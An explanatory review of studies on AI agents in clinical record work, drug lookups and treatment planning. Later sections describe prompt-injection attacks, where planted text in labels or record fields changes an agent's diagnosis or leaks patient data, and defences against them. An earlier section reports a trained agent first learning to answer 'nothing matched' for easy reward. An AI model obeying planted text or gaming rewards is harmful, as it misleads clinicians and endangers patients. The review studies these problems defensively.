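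Changing the model affected scores less than changing the strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B all scored between 44% and 47% when they could use code and take several turns. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers limited each to 32,000 tokens at a time, far less than current models can handle. A higher limit would help with recall, but an agent would still have to find out which code the hospital uses in its records.

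### Leaving the counting to code

A study at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, tested nine models without making them search for the data. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, sampled 50,000 emergency visits from 2024 and gave the models small tables drawn from them. The tables had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. In one task, the model counted the rows that met a single condition. In the other, it had to apply several conditions at once, including exclusions.

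When the models had to answer directly, GPT-4o got 49% of the multi-condition questions right and Llama 3.3 70B got 46%. Asking them to reason step by step raised these scores to 77% and 86%. The gains shrank as the tables grew, and GPT-4o's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Extra rows hurt much more than extra columns, which suggests that the models were losing track of the count more than misunderstanding the conditions. Twenty-five rows is not many, since a patient who spends a week in intensive care can easily have more potassium results than that.

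When the models wrote Python code for the multi-condition task and a computer ran it, GPT-4o and the two Qwen 2.5 models were almost perfect. But a code tool does not make every model safe. Llama 3.3 70B, the best at step-by-step reasoning, failed to return its code in the required format in 98% of attempts. Three smaller "distilled" models, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, failed to do so in 34% to 50% of attempts. The code test also used only 50 questions per model, compared with 1,250 for each of the other methods.

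These models are old and current ones count better, but there is still good reason to use code. A program that filters 25 rows correctly will filter 2,500 correctly, and a reviewer can read it. Klang and colleagues excluded every visit with missing data, so their study cannot show how well code handles missing data. Code that runs perfectly on the wrong entries gives a wrong answer with no error message, as happened with the ostomy count.

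### Training a model on one hospital's habits

Hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers often have to use small models with downloadable weights, and these do badly on FHIR questions without further training. The reinforcement learning study trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, on FHIR-AgentBench. The model could use one tool to fetch all of a patient's entries of one type and another to run Python, and it had to answer within six turns.

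For each practice question, the model made eight attempts. An LLM judge gave an attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the behaviour in the correct attempts more likely and the behaviour in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Dropping such groups improved results from 64% for the best version without this filter to 77% for the version with it.

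The untrained model scored 19.7% on the 424 validation questions. After training, it averaged 76.7%, ahead of o4-mini (47%), Gemini 3 Flash (52%) and the far larger GLM-5 (59%), none of which had this training. It also became more consistent. Before training, it answered 47% of questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but its average score per attempt was under 20%. After training, those figures were 80% and 77%.

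The model first learned to answer that nothing matched, because that was the easiest way to earn a reward. This was the correct answer to 110 of the 424 questions, so a model that always gave it would have scored about 26%, more than the untrained model did. The model learned to search the data only later, and its accuracy on the questions with empty answers then fell somewhat. A hospital that trains an agent this way should therefore score the empty and non-empty questions separately, since the overall score can rise while the agent is mostly learning to answer that nothing matched.

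The model was trained and tested on the same server, with records from the same 100-patient dataset. Part of what it learned was that server's conventions. This is useful for an agent that will work in only one hospital, but it may not help at another, where potassium may have a different code. Even on the server it was trained on, the model did not reliably follow the link from a drug order to the drug's name.

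### Right answers from failed searches

An agent that reports finding nothing in a chart may have missed the information, or the information may really be absent. A test that grades only the final answer cannot separate a failed search from a correct finding of absence. Cuturrufo and colleagues built a test that can. Each question concerns a claim about the chart, such as that a patient received a vaccine at their last completed visit. The agent must label the claim as supported, refuted, lacking sufficient evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. They made four versions of each synthetic chart, one for each label, and kept the question the same.

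With a hint that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", GPT-5.6 Luna got the labels, citations and searches right in 51.3% of runs, up from 40.7%. But on the 900 charts that lacked the evidence, the share of correct "insufficient evidence" labels fell from 49% to 29%.

Judging by the logs, the hint probably exposed a weakness in interpretation that failed searches had been hiding. Without the hint, the agent found the relevant visit in only 661 of those 900 charts. Where it found nothing, "insufficient evidence" was a natural answer and happened to be correct. With the hint, it found the visit every time and had to interpret it. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 were on charts where the agent found the visit only with the hint. Accuracy barely changed on the charts where it found the visit both times.

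The hint raised GPT-5.6 Terra's overall success rate from 36% to 80% but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A second experiment used edited charts from 74 real MIMIC-IV patients and gave Luna and Terra the rules for searching and citing. Nearly all their searches succeeded, but they labelled missing evidence correctly in only 1 of 296 runs. When the researchers also explained what each record status meant for the label, both models got all 296 right. This mostly shows that the models can follow a rule they are given, but a hospital could easily do the same by writing down which statuses count as a valid result, a cancelled test or a mistake.

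### When the record cannot settle the question

Abstention is hard to test because someone has to decide which questions the agent should decline to answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* has 25 audit questions written by clinicians, each applied to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, for a total of 750 cases. The agent investigates the record and returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous.

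One question is whether a patient had an acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. Damaged kidneys let creatinine, a waste product, build up in the blood. The answer is yes if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. To answer no, the agent needs at least two results from those 48 hours, because a single normal value could precede the peak. With fewer than two results and no such rise, the answer is lack of data. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, creatinine no longer reflects how well the patient's own kidneys work, so the case is ambiguous however many results there are.

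Missing results and unreliable results call for different responses. If a patient has no recent potassium result, someone should order the test. If the only result came from a damaged blood sample, the clinician should not rely on it, because burst red cells can leak potassium and raise the reading.

The 16 systems tested in 2026 chose the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. They include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and are much more recent than the models in FHIR-AgentBench, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. The table shows seven of the 16, including those with the highest and lowest results on each measure.

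| System | Correct verdict | Correct without a prohibited shortcut | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 38.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
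| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

#### Why shortcuts lower the score

For each question, clinicians listed three to eight things an agent must not do, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone or treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. An LLM judge checks the agent's report and its log of tool calls against the list. A correct verdict earns no credit if the agent did anything on the list, which lowers the systems' accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

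In the CT question, suppose a doctor orders the scan at noon, the patient has it at six, and the agent counts 48 hours from noon. If creatinine jumps the next morning, the agent correctly answers yes, because the jump falls within 48 hours of both the order and the scan. But the same method would miss the injury in a patient whose creatinine rises 50 hours after the order, which is 44 hours after the scan. Plain accuracy counts the first case as correct, while the stricter score counts it as a mistake, even though the answer was right.

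The penalty affects GPT-5.5 least and Gemini 3.1 Pro most. Gemini loses about one in five of its correct verdicts and drops from close to the leaders to well behind them. However, the stricter score depends on how clearly the clinicians wrote their rules. When five LLM judges graded the same runs, they disagreed on about 16% of the criteria, often on rules that an expert had also found underspecified.

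#### Committing too often

Over-commitment, the share of indeterminate cases in which a system answered yes or no, ranged from 21.3% to 55.3%. Over-abstention, the share of answerable cases in which a system declined to answer, ranged from 7.3% to 16.5%. All 16 systems had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention.

That comparison can mislead a little, because most cases were answerable. The published percentages fit a split of 150 indeterminate cases and 600 answerable ones. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 58 indeterminate cases and abstained on about 46 answerable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious on indeterminate cases, answered about 32 of them and abstained on about 67 answerable ones. Needless abstentions are usually less dangerous, but clinicians who get too many will stop reading them. The balance between the two errors would differ in a real hospital, because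 the researchers chose the mix of cases for testing, not to match what clinicians see.

One case shows how the errors arise. A patient with cirrhosis came in with confusion caused by liver failure and had fluid in the abdomen. Such fluid can become infected, and the infection can trigger the confusion, but nobody had taken a sample to check. The correct verdict on whether the patient had this infection was therefore "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them answered that there was no infection, treating a missing test as a negative one. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that the test should have been done but still answered no. The three systems that chose the right verdict met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation.

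#### Who decided the right verdicts

Clinicians wrote and checked the rules for each question, but AI systems applied them to the patients. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all 750 cases using the full rules, which the tested systems did not have. All three agreed on 556 cases. They split two to one on 183, where the majority decided, and gave three different verdicts on the other 11, which clinicians decided.

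Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases. In the 70 cases where the three systems had reached a majority verdict, the clinician agreed with it 64 times, including all of the unanimous cases and 18 of the 24 split ones. If the same proportion of split verdicts is wrong across the full set, about 46 of the 750 reference verdicts are wrong, or roughly 6%. That is too few to account for the systems' errors, but enough that small differences in the ranking are not meaningful.

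The review was not fully independent, because the clinicians worked from the three systems' reports and did not search the records themselves. If all three systems had overlooked the same note, the clinician would probably have missed it too. GPT-5.5 also helped set the reference verdicts and then came first in the test. Its role may have favoured it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped set the verdicts and ranked in the middle. On a smaller set of cases that two clinicians each reviewed, they agreed only 80% of the time, so a panel of doctors would not have produced perfect reference answers either.

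#### Asking again does not help much

Running an agent several times and trusting only the answers that stay the same can miss errors, because agents sometimes repeat their mistakes. In a test of the benchmark, five systems each attempted 148 cases three times, with extra indeterminate cases included. Average accuracy was between 61% and 73%, but the systems got only 48% to 64% of cases right on all three attempts. On 14% to 21% of cases, they gave the same wrong verdict every time. More reasoning made little difference for Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 72% more text at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, while its accuracy went from 71.6% to 72.3%.

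Disagreement between runs is a good reason to send a case to a clinician. Agreement is weak evidence that the agent was right, because an agent that searches for the wrong potassium code and finds nothing will probably do the same on the next run.

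## Using drug databases, guidelines and other outside sources

Suppose the agent in the potassium example has searched the chart properly. The latest value is 3.1, no replacement order is active, and the hospital's rule gives a dose of 40 mEq. The drug list also shows that the patient takes Dyazide for high blood pressure. But the chart doesn't show that Dyazide combines two diuretics, one of which, triamterene, makes the body hold on to potassium. It also doesn't include the US label's advice that people on Dyazide should take potassium supplements only if their level is severely low, because taking both can raise it quickly.

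An agent that looks up a drug warning can show the clinician the passage. A current model may well be able to give the warning from its training alone, but the clinician then has no way to check the source, and the training doesn't cover drugs that came out after it ended.

### What each source supplies

On the day it announced the Epic connection, OpenAI released a read-only plugin that lets ChatGPT search nine official US sources. The plugin cannot open patient charts. OpenAI's *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex* describes what each source contains and, at least as usefully, what it does not establish. The first five rows of the table follow that page, and the last two cover sources outside the plugin.

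| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm | Standard drug names, identifiers and related drugs | The right dose, and whether one product can replace another |
| DailyMed | Official drug labels, ingredients and packaging | What a warning means for a particular patient |
| openFDA | Recalls and totals of reported side effects | Whether the drug caused them, and how often they occur |
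| ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials, locations and eligibility criteria | Whether the trial still has places and will accept the patient |
| PubMed | Research abstracts and some full papers | Whether a study is sound and applies to the case |
| Clinical guidelines | Recommended tests and treatments for a condition | How to treat someone with several conditions at once |
| Local hospital policy | Dosing rules, stocked drugs and who may order them | Whether a standard rule suits an unusual patient |

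The plugin's other four sources provide information on Medicare coverage, Medicare payments, facility quality and provider registration. None of the nine is a dedicated collection of guidelines, and none contains a hospital's own policies, so the hospital would have to supply its potassium dosing rule separately.

The accuracy ratings mentioned earlier, with more than 93% of responses rated "good" or better on each of five data sources, concern this kind of work. OpenAI does not name the five sources, so a hospital cannot tell whether they include DailyMed, where a mistake could affect a prescription. Physicians reviewed hundreds of responses, but OpenAI does not give the number per source. With 60 responses for a source, a result of 93% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 97%. Physicians rated the responses in two rounds, and OpenAI does not say whether it changed the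 system between them.

### From a drug list to a cited answer

For the patient on Dyazide, the lookup has five steps:

1. **Match the patient's facts to the source's terms.** RxNorm links the brand name to its ingredients, hydrochlorothiazide and triamterene. Without that link, an agent that searches the drug list for "triamterene" finds nothing.
2. **Retrieve the right passage.** The agent needs the interaction sections of both labels, the one for Dyazide and the one for the potassium product, because a warning may appear in only one of them.
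3. **Check the version and the population.** Manufacturers revise labels, and doses for children, older people or patients with kidney disease are often in sections of their own.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** The hospital's rule leads to 40 mEq, while the label restricts supplements. The rule is a default for ordinary patients and the restriction concerns this particular combination, so the agent should hold the order and put the conflict to the clinician.
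5. **Cite.** The agent gives the source, its date and the section, so that the clinician can check the claim in a few seconds.

A correct answer can hide an error in the first step, identifying the drug. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the drug names in 626 questions with descriptions of the drugs. Their agent chose the right answer 90% of the time but identified the right drug only 60% of the time. GPT-4o had a similar gap, at 86% and 56%. Many drugs in a class share the same warnings, so a model can often answer correctly about a drug it has misidentified, but the same mistake could lead to a wrong dose for a patient.

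### Looking drug facts up

TxAgent, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, has 211 tools, most of which query official drug labels or databases of diseases and their biological targets. That is too many to describe in every prompt. When the agent needs a tool, it writes a short description of it, and a separate search model returns the closest candidates. The agent picks one, reads the result and decides whether to call another.

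One question concerned a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who wanted a treatment without steroids. The agent listed ten drugs for the disease and chose Duvyzat. It then tried to confirm that children can take it, using a tool that finds drugs by their paediatric use, but the search returned nothing relevant. The agent looked for another tool and found one that takes a drug's name and returns the paediatric section of its label. This confirmed that Duvyzat is suitable from the age of six. In another case, a 70-year-old with schizophrenia asked for the maximum dose of Cobenfy. The agent fetched the sections on dosing and older patients together, and correctly gave the lower limit for older people.

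A third example is less reassuring. For a patient with high blood pressure and a second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical system, the agent retrieved ten blood pressure drugs, removed the two whose labels list "AV block" as a reason not to use them, and offered the other eight. But some labels call the same problem "heart block", so a search that depends on exact wording could leave a dangerous drug on the list, just as a search with the wrong laboratory code can miss a potassium result.

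Gao and colleagues built TxAgent on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it on about 85,000 worked examples containing about 282,000 tool calls. They tested it on drugs approved in 2024, which they had kept out of the training data. On 3,168 questions about drug facts, TxAgent answered 92.1% correctly without seeing the answer options, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. On 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient, it scored 75.0%, compared with about 61% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

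Those comparisons favour TxAgent because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had to answer without tools, about drugs that were probably too new for them to know. The questions also came largely from the same labels that TxAgent could look up. A more informative experiment replaced only TxAgent's tools, using a language model that made up their responses. When that model was GPT-4o, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about drug facts fell from 93.8% to 72.7%, so access to real data accounted for about 21 points.

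Access to tools alone isn't enough, though. Two other models of the same size, both already trained to call tools, had access to all 211 tools but gave no valid answer to more than half of the drug questions. They often repeated their first call until they ran out of turns.

CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition, used TxAgent as its starting point. *MedAI* (2025), which describes one entry, traces many of TxAgent's reasoning errors to failed retrieval, and its team added DailyMed to get current drug labels. *CureAgent* (2025) reports that small open models without special training often scored below 30% because they struggled to use the competition's tools. Those models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and current models handle unfamiliar tools far better. Zitnik Lab (2026) has since introduced ATHENA, a treatment agent trained by reinforcement learning on 212 tools.

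### Finding a guideline and following it

Guidelines are harder to search than drug labels, which are short and have standard headings. A guideline typically runs to 30 to 50 pages, and a patient with two conditions may need two of them. AMIE, a research system from Google, learns about a patient through a text conversation, then uses guidelines to plan their tests and treatment. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave it 627 documents: 527 from NICE, which issues national guidance in England, and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Together they came to 10.5 million tokens, about five times what the underlying Gemini model could read at once.

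AMIE first writes up to five search queries and compares them with the title and a short summary of every document. It takes the best matches until they fill 256,000 tokens, usually about six documents, and reads them whole. Many retrieval systems instead cut documents into short passages and fetch only the closest matches. Reading whole guidelines takes more computation, but it lets AMIE see each recommendation together with its exceptions. While the search runs, AMIE drafts four plans without the guidelines, then uses the retrieved documents to merge them into one.

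The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that this search found more than 90% of the guidelines the case writers considered relevant. The figure comes from 20 practice cases. The true share of useful documents may be higher, because other guidelines could also have supported a good plan.

#### What the citations guarantee

AMIE's software lets the model name only retrieved documents in the citation field. This prevents the model from citing an invented guideline, as chatbots are known to do, but it doesn't ensure that the guideline supports the recommendation. The citation also points to a whole document, so a clinician checking it may have to search through 50 pages.

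An example plan in the supplement, for a man with a suspected adrenal tumour, has 14 items, ten of which have citations. The only drug it recommends, a painkiller for his headaches, has none. This is probably harmless here, but a hospital could reasonably require a citation for every drug and have software reject any plan that is missing one.

#### Doctors with the same guidelines

Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases, each played by a patient actor over three visits. AMIE and the doctors could consult the same 627 documents. Specialists rated the resulting plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

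AMIE and the doctors were about equally good at choosing applicable guidelines, but the specialists rated AMIE higher on whether the treatments then matched them, by 93% to 75% at the second visit and 97% to 79% at the third. The doctors' lower scores therefore came mostly from departing from guidelines they had chosen correctly. Some of those departures may have been mistakes, but others may reflect sensible habits from a different health system, since the doctors worked in Canada and India and the guidelines were British. Each case was also built around two of the guidelines, which rewards following them closely. Experienced doctors deviate from guidelines more often than novices do, and they cannot get credit in a test like this when they are right to do so.

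Liévin and colleagues suggest that a clinic could replace the British documents with World Health Organization ones, or a hospital could add its own rules about drug shortages. This is attractive because nobody would have to retrain the model. They have not tested it, however, and a two-page local policy may be harder to find among hundreds of long guidelines than another long one would be.

#### Reading the right label and still getting it wrong

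The same researchers wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from US and British drug references. Pharmacists revised the questions and rated their difficulty. AMIE searched for the information itself, while the doctors received the relevant label.

| Questions | Doctors, from memory | Doctors, with the label | AMIE, from memory | AMIE, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 47% | 67% | 53% | 74% |
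| Harder (318) | 42% | 48% | 51% | 58% |

The references raised scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but only six or seven on the harder ones. Even with the correct drug label, the doctors got about half of the harder questions wrong. The researchers had deliberately kept questions that Gemini could not answer without the label, so the scores probably understate how well the doctors and AMIE would do on everyday questions. AMIE runs on an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer general models, including GPT-5, did about as well as AMIE when the researchers gave them the label directly.

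### Choosing between two versions of a guideline

Both systems treat what they retrieve as genuine. A hospital's document store can contain an old version of a guideline, a badly copied one, or one that somebody has tampered with. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a preprint from Mount Sinai, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell authentic guideline excerpts from altered ones. They wrote 500 hospital cases and paired an authentic excerpt for each with an altered copy, which might omit a drug warning, change a dose or add an invented citation. Each of 21 models was asked to choose the more trustworthy excerpt in every pair, giving 10,500 choices in total.

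The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They did worst with the changes most likely to hurt someone, choosing the altered copy 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning and 54.2% when it had a wrong dose. When the altered copy was labeled as archived, they chose it in only 11.9% of cases.

The order of the two excerpts affected the models' choices more than the content did. Models picked the first excerpt in 72.7% of choices overall, 82.3% when it was authentic and 63.3% when it was altered, a difference of 19 points. Accuracy fell by about 46 points, from 82.3% to 36.7%, when the authentic excerpt came second instead of first.

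In two thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent, apparently because it had missed the difference between them. In another 18%, it gave the order of the excerpts as its reason.

#### How far to trust the figures

The set-up was much simpler than a working agent. Each model had one turn, no tools and no way to look up the original guideline, and it had to choose an excerpt. In 8.5% of the wrong choices, the model wrote that neither excerpt answered the question but still picked one. Several of the models were small or old, including Llama 3.2 3B and Mixtral 8x7B, which came last at 44% correct. DeepSeek Reasoner came first at 78.2%, and the three reasoning models averaged 71.2%, against 57.4% for the rest. Stronger current models would probably do better, although even DeepSeek Reasoner scored below 50% on missing warnings and wrong doses.

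Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The counts for the ten kinds of alteration add up to 12,002, but there were only 10,500 choices. Together the counts imply that the models chose the altered version 46.8% of the time, well above the headline figure of 40.6%. The ranking of the alterations may still be right, but the individual percentages are unreliable. Omar and colleagues also give the number of first-place choices as 7,839, which would be 74.7% of the total. The accuracy figures for the two orders imply 72.7%, so the count is probably wrong. The paper also gives the share of mistakes made with high confidence as 35.5% in one place and 44.3% in another.

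The effect of order still holds, because it is too large to come from a miscount. Omar and colleagues did not test any remedies, but a developer could easily check for the effect by asking the model to compare the same two documents twice, with the order reversed the second time, and sending the case to a person if the choice changes. The result for archived versions suggests another remedy, which is keeping the date and status attached to every document so that ordinary software can remove outdated versions before the model sees them.

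### Planted text and leaking searches

Most of the altered guidelines contained incorrect information but no commands. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a document, a web page or a field in the record, usually so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives the clinician's request and the retrieved text as one stream of words, with no dependable boundary between them. Planted text that reads like a colleague's opinion or a new recommendation, rather than a command, can also lead the model to change its advice.

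A prompt injection can also make an agent disclose patient data if the agent can both read charts and send searches to outside sources. Even without an attacker, the agent can leak data by putting too much detail in a search. To check a drug's interaction with Dyazide, it needs to send only the two drug names. If it adds the patient's name and date of birth, those details go to whoever runs the database.

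OpenAI tells users of its plugin to keep names, record numbers and other identifying details out of these searches. It also warns that a hospital's privacy agreement with OpenAI does not automatically cover the outside source, which may have its own rules about storing requests. Instructing users is a weak safeguard when the model writes the searches. A filter that removes identifiers from every outgoing request would be stronger, but it could miss combinations of details, such as a rare disease, an age and a small town, that can identify someone without a name.

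### What the defences achieve

The simplest defence is to limit the agent to a list of trusted sources. AMIE reads only its 627 documents, and OpenAI's plugin searches only its nine databases. This excludes most of the web, but it depends on the listed sources staying reliable. PubMed is a trustworthy index, but the papers in it vary widely in quality. A faulty import can introduce errors into a hospital's own document store. None of these studies measured how much a source list alone reduces successful attacks.

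#### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured the effect of narrower permissions in an application that writes medical reports, some about suspected Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had every tool and all the data. The new design split the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools for its part, and software blocked any tool call not on that agent's list. In May and June 2026, Kearns ran 40 attacks against both designs with each of five small or inexpensive models. The patients were synthetic.

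| Planted text | Success, old design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference database | 31% | 10% |
| In the patient's record fields | 42% | 25% |
| Either place, aimed at anything beyond the report's diagnosis | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Either place, aimed at changing the diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |

The new design nearly eliminated attacks that tried to extract data, misuse tools or replace the report. In six of the attacks it stopped, the model was still misled into attempting a forbidden call, but the software blocked it. The new design also raised the accuracy of ordinary reports from 72.5% to 86.5%.

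Permissions did much less to protect the diagnosis, because the agent is supposed to write one. When the planted text was in the patient's record fields, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded 76.7% of the time before the redesign and 73.3% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Kearns also changed several things at once. Of the 43 attacks that only the new design stopped, the list of allowed tools blocked six and a filter on incoming requests blocked at most six more. It is unclear from the logs what stopped the rest.

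#### Separating data from instructions

A more thorough approach is to fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In a system called CaMeL, which Kearns summarises, the steps come only from the user's request, and retrieved text cannot add or change them. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. For the potassium task, the plan would be to read the result, read the drug list, fetch two labels and write a draft order. A sentence planted in a label could not add a step that emails the chart to someone. CaMeL solved most tasks with provable protection on a general test of agent security, but fewer than an unprotected agent would.

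This is a drawback in clinical work, where the next step often depends on the last result. It also does not solve the problem Kearns found, because a false sentence in the label could still change the dose without changing any of the steps.

Merely marking the data in the prompt does not work. In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested this and six other existing defences on medical multi-agent systems, in which several models discuss a case before deciding. They added one misleading passage to each of 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam, using eight styles of passage. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to the wrong option the attacker wanted. The table shows the results for one of these systems, MDAgents, running on two models.

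| Defence | Success with Qwen3.8-27B | Success with Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the data | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Task repeated after the data | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspect records | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel, which also flags them | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspect text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
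| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist | not applicable | 54.7% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The attacks misled a single Llama model 52.2% of the time, and a team of Llama agents did worse. All the agents read the same planted passage, so they tended to make the same mistake and agree with one another rather than catch it.

#### Checking the claims instead of hunting for the attack

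The last row of the table is Sakib and colleagues' own method, which builds on the following result. After a model had followed a planted passage, the researchers showed it the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases, which suggests that it could usually recognise the bad advice but still followed it when it was mixed in with the rest of the record.

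Their method therefore makes that check a separate step. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A larger model looks for any judgement that supports the system's answer. If it finds one, it compares every judgement with the findings alone, without seeing the answer. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again. In one case, a planted note had changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. The check removed the note, and the system recommended the medication again.

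The defence cost about $2 per 1,000 records and changed accuracy on records without an attack by no more than half a point. However, the records came from exam questions and were far shorter than real charts. The defence was weaker on a test with free-text answers, where harmful recommendations from MDAgents with Qwen fell only from 26.5% to 14.1%. An attacker who could see the answers and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

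The more awkward problem for an agent that uses outside sources is that the defence also discards true information. When Sakib and colleagues added correct notes to the hardest set of questions, accuracy rose from 37% to 83%, but it fell back to 52% with the defence switched on. The checking model keeps only statements it can confirm from the findings and its own medical knowledge, so it tends to delete information outside that knowledge. It could delete a warning about a drug approved last month, which is the kind of fact an agent would look up in DailyMed.

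Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources. This should help, but the whole system would again depend on those sources. Their method also assumes that the patient's findings are correct. If someone changed the potassium value in the record from 4.1 to 3.1, every check against the findings would support the order, and only a comparison with the laboratory's own system would reveal the change.

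## Taking a patient's case from chart to treatment plan

The potassium task includes a rule to give a set dose when the level is below 3.5. Most clinical decisions have no such rule. For the patient on Dyazide, a doctor would also want to know why the potassium is low, whether to change the blood pressure drug and when to test again. An agent that manages a whole case has to choose which facts to look for, make a diagnosis and plan treatment that suits the patient.

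Two studies from 2026 tested agents on whole cases, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, an agent running on an old model diagnosed emergency patients more accurately than board-certified doctors did. In the other, the best of 12 newer models completed fewer than half of the tasks.

### Emergency patients in a simulated hospital

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that handles an emergency visit from the first complaint to admission. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and calls another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to plan. The researchers tested it on 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had one of eight diseases: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lungs or pancreatic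 cancer.

MIRA starts with only the patient's main symptom. A second language model plays the patient and answers MIRA's questions using the history in the real patient's discharge summary. MIRA can also call 11 tools to examine the patient, order blood, urine and microbiology tests, request scans, prescribe drugs, and find and book procedures. When it orders a test, it gets the real patient's result from the first 24 hours in hospital. The visit ends when MIRA admits the patient with a diagnosis.

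MIRA's tools offer more than 85,000 options, though over 80,000 of these are procedure codes that it finds by text search. For blood tests, it chooses from 246 codes, and the software prevents it from producing any others. This fixed list removes a risk present in real hospital records, where MIRA could miss a potassium result stored under an unfamiliar local code.

MIRA named the right disease in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%). Four board-certified doctors from a German university hospital worked through 311 of the cases, each taking about a quarter, with the same simulated patient and tools as MIRA.

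| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Blood tests in the real record that they also ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Procedures in the real record that they also requested | 53.5% | 38.3% |

MIRA correctly diagnosed 273 of the 311 patients, and the doctors correctly diagnosed 243. A second group, four residents and two board-certified doctors, correctly diagnosed 221.

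The lead is too large to be chance, but it is hard to apply to a real emergency department because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the one at discharge, to leave out people whose disease became clear only later. The doctors who originally treated these patients had therefore reached a matching diagnosis every time. If experienced doctors manage only 78% on the same patients in a simulation, the simulation probably takes away something they rely on, such as seeing the patient. The doctors in the simulation also had to tick blood tests one by one, because the researchers offered no ready-made panels. This is no burden for a language model, and it may explain part of the gap in blood tests.

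Ordering more of the tests in the real record doesn't necessarily show better judgement. The mixed group ordered 34.6% of them, more than the board-certified doctors did, but also made more wrong diagnoses.

### MIRA's treatments, admissions and prescriptions

MIRA requested the standard keyhole operation for all 124 appendicitis patients whose records listed it. Its overall score for procedures was lower, at 53.5%, partly because the records included some procedures that became necessary only later in the hospital stay, which nobody could have requested on the first day.

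Ferber and colleagues compared drug prescriptions with published guidelines. MIRA followed the guidelines more often than the board-certified doctors did, by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, it was much more likely to prescribe intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. The comparison covers only patients whom both MIRA and the doctors diagnosed correctly, and it excludes pancreatic cancer. Some of the gap may also come from the study's set-up, because doctors filling in a research form may not write down fluids that any ward would give.

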